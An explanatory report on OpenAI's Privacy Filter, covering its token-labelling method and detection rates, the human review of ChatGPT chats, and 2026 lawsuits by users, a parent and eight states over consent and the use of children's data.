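The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token one of 33 labels. One label means the token is not personal. Each of the other 32 combines one of eight categories of personal detail with the token's position, which can be the beginning, middle, end or whole of the detail. The software then chooses the most probable valid sequence of labels, so a detail cannot end before it begins, and replaces each detail with the name of its category.

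In OpenAI's sample email about a product launch, the filter removes the names, email address, phone number and a file number. The subject of the meeting stays readable. The filter also masks the launch date, which is not personal.

OpenAI (2026) published more detailed tests in the filter's model card, a document describing how a model works and where it fails. It had its GPT models write simple English sentences containing invented details. Some sentences had a clue before the detail, such as "This is my home landline number", some had one after it, and the rest had none. The table shows the share of details that the filter found.

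| Detail | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100.0% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Account number | 100.0% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| Private web or IP address | 94.2% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Date, such as a birth date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Password or access key | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Street address or location | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

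The filter did much worse on these sentences, especially with addresses, than the 98% it achieved on a standard test set. OpenAI calls the sentences toy data and wrote them to find the filter's limits, so the results do not show how often it fails on real chats.

The filter also has trouble with long conversations. A user might write that "marigold" will stand for their electricity account number and give the number much later. The filter misses more of these numbers as the distance grows, which OpenAI says is probably because the filter's training data contained few such cases. A clue more than 1,024 tokens away, or roughly 750 English words, cannot affect the label at all, because each of the model's eight layers passes information across at most 128 tokens in either direction.

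The filter is also weaker outside English. On the standard test set, it found 96.5% of the personal details in English text. On similar text in 13 languages that were rare or missing in its training data, it found between 80.1% (Hausa) and 93.1% (Portuguese), so people who write in these languages are more exposed.

The filter found only 79.5% of the personal text in invented medical consultations and legal questions, partly because the data set contained unusual account numbers. After OpenAI fine-tuned it on a tenth of the training examples, it found 96.0%. The company uses a fine-tuned version internally, which may therefore perform better than the published model. The model card has no figures for that version, so outsiders cannot tell how many personal details reach the reviewers.

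OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to focus on identifiers and often to keep context that is not closely tied to a person, so much of a conversation would remain readable even if the filter made no mistakes. OpenAI says the filter "is not an anonymization tool".

### Chats that OpenAI has already selected

OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, so a user who learned of Project Lily on 14 September and turned training off that day would not have protected earlier ones. Under the company's published rules, chats it had already selected stay available for review and training.

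Deleting the chat may not help either, because OpenAI's promise to delete does not cover chats it has already detached from the account. Conversations in Project Lily reach reviewers without usernames and after filtering, so OpenAI can probably keep them after the user deletes them.

### Whether users knew that strangers might read their chats

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not answer, but pointed to a help page after the report appeared.

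OpenAI had told users about human review, though not prominently. The pop-up window at ChatGPT's launch mentioned AI trainers, and the help pages now mention outside providers.

OpenAI's privacy policy is a weaker defence. It permits the company to use content to improve its models and to share data with service providers, but an ordinary reader would not learn from it that a stranger may read their private conversations, such as one about a divorce. They may assume that computers do the training and that the service providers run servers or process payments. To realise otherwise, they would have to know that training depends on people's ratings, that OpenAI hires other companies to supply those people, and that the reviewers may receive whole conversations.

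Similarly, neither Ring's early terms nor Google's terms for its Assistant mentioned that people might watch or listen to the recordings. The FTC's order later required Ring to get express consent for such viewing. Ring settled, so its case is not binding precedent. OpenAI is also in a better position than either company was because its help pages mention reviewers.

European law is stricter about when and how a company must inform people. Constantin points to *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company or public body must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. OpenAI therefore cannot justify silence by saying that its contractors see no usernames.

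The judgment does not decide whether "service providers" is an adequate description. The GDPR allows a company to name categories of recipients instead of individual firms, so OpenAI can argue that it has complied. But the GDPR also requires clear information, and Italy's Garante found OpenAI's phrase about improving services too vague. In that decision, €9 million of the fine was for processing without an adequate legal basis. Constantin cites the decision, but the Rome court had already annulled it.

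There is little evidence of what users believe. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users did not know contractors might read their chats: "I don't think they would imagine some contractor somewhere". This is plausible, but it is one worker's opinion. A better test would be to show people the privacy policy and the help page separately, and ask after each whether they think someone outside OpenAI might read their chats.

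### The suit over outside reviewers

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in mid-September 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations and that "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent. The "millions" figure is an allegation, though a few hundred reviewers could reach it within a year.

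OpenAI will probably answer that users agreed. In a separate suit over trackers that allegedly sent ChatGPT queries to Meta and Google, it has argued that the user consented to terms and a privacy policy that "expressly inform users" that their prompts may go to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). If a court accepted this argument, the suit over contractors reading chats would be much harder to win, since contractors are third parties too. The plaintiffs could reply that users who agreed to disclosure in general did not agree to let people read their chats.

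The two ChatGPT users may also struggle to show that the practice harmed them personally, because OpenAI removes usernames before review and users cannot tell which conversations it selected. A judge dismissed the suit over Gemini in Gmail because the plaintiffs had not shown personal harm. The plaintiffs suing Otter.ai had an easier task, since they knew which meetings Otter had recorded. ChatGPT's terms also contain an arbitration clause, and a similar clause took the Figma case out of court.

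The allegation remained undecided in early December 2026, less than three months after the plaintiffs filed.

### Children's chats and contracts with minors

On 13 October 2026 a parent from Hawaii sued OpenAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California on behalf of two children, aged 12 and 16. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*, the suit accuses the company of taking sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and training language models on it. The case, *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, is also a proposed class action.

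Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) describes the complaint. To open an account, children give a name, say they are at least 13 and click "Continue". The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI does not contact parents, that ChatGPT draws out information about health, family and relationships, and that the company builds a profile of each child. King and colleagues had inferred from OpenAI's policies that it appeared to train on teenagers' chats.

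Most disputes over consent turn on what the user understood. The plaintiffs in this case argue that a child's agreement does not count, however clear the terms are. They rely on two parts of Californian law:

- Under section 6701 of the Family Code, a minor cannot "give a delegation of power" or make a contract about personal property that is not in the minor's immediate possession or control. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT's terms are such a contract and have been void from the start.
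- Under section 1568.5 of the Civil Code, a minor's statement that a parent has consented does not count as consent. OpenAI could not then rely on a child's assurance that a parent had agreed.

If the terms are void, so is their arbitration clause, which would keep the case in court. The plaintiffs also say that section 6701 applies regardless of what the company knew, so a child who typed a false age would still be protected. Section 6701 would then reach much further than COPPA, the children's privacy law. COPPA does not protect the 16-year-old, and on a service for the general public it protects the 12-year-old only if the company knows the child's age.

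The weakest step in the plaintiffs' argument may be the claim that the terms concern property outside the child's possession or control. A court would first have to treat a chat as property. It would then have to decide when the child loses control of it, because the child has complete control of a message while typing it, but OpenAI holds it once it is sent. The plaintiffs call the application of these laws "straightforward" but acknowledge that no one has ever asked a California court to apply them to an AI company. They will also have to show that California law governs the claims of children in Hawaii.

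The proposed class includes everyone in the United States who clicked "Continue" before turning 18 and has since given ChatGPT at least one token of data, going back to November 2022. Some members are now adults. The plaintiffs want the court to declare the terms void and OpenAI's method of obtaining parental consent ineffective. They also ask for restitution or OpenAI's profits from the data, punitive damages, legal fees, and a share in the company or the cash value of that share.

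To justify the share, they compare OpenAI to someone who steals grapes and makes wine, and who then owes the victim the value of the wine. They propose to set any award in proportion to the tokens each child contributed. The result would depend heavily on what the court compared those tokens with. Suppose a child typed 100,000 tokens, the company had trained on 20 trillion tokens in all, and the court accepted the plaintiffs' valuation of $1 trillion:

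100,000 ÷ 20 trillion × $1 trillion = $5,000

With ten times as much training data, the child would get $500. The calculation also credits all of the company's value to its data, and none to its engineers, computers or investors. In the Alexa case, by contrast, Amazon paid its $25 million penalty over children's recordings to the government. Bot Mutiny does not list deletion of OpenAI's models among the plaintiffs' demands.

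OpenAI had not filed an answer when Bot Mutiny reported on the case on 14 October. According to the plaintiffs, the company accepts that it needs parental consent and says its terms allow it to use children's data. A company that waives formal delivery of a federal lawsuit normally has 60 days to respond, so OpenAI's answer may not be due until mid-December. No ruling on the terms was known by early December 2026.

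### The states' claims about children's data

On 14 October the attorneys general of eight states announced separate suits against OpenAI. They used the same outside lawyers, and many passages in the suits are identical. The cases are in the state courts of Maricopa County (Arizona), Faulkner County (Arkansas), Ada County (Idaho), Polk County (Iowa), Shawnee County (Kansas), Lewis and Clark County (Montana), Buffalo County (Nebraska) and Mason County (West Virginia).

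The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a secondary claim that the company collected and used children's data without proper consent and did not do enough to find out which users were children. Montana bases a claim on its state privacy law. These claims cover the collection and use of data generally, so a state could succeed without proving that OpenAI trained a model on any particular child's chats.

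OpenAI responded that it had built industry-leading protections for different age groups, which addresses the states' charge about safety more directly than the one about consent. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, and Bernard and Hendrix expect courts in nine states to consider many of the same claims at the same time. The courts may reach different conclusions, since each state has its own consumer and privacy laws. In early December 2026, the eight new cases were less than two months old, and no judge was known to have ruled on the claims about data.
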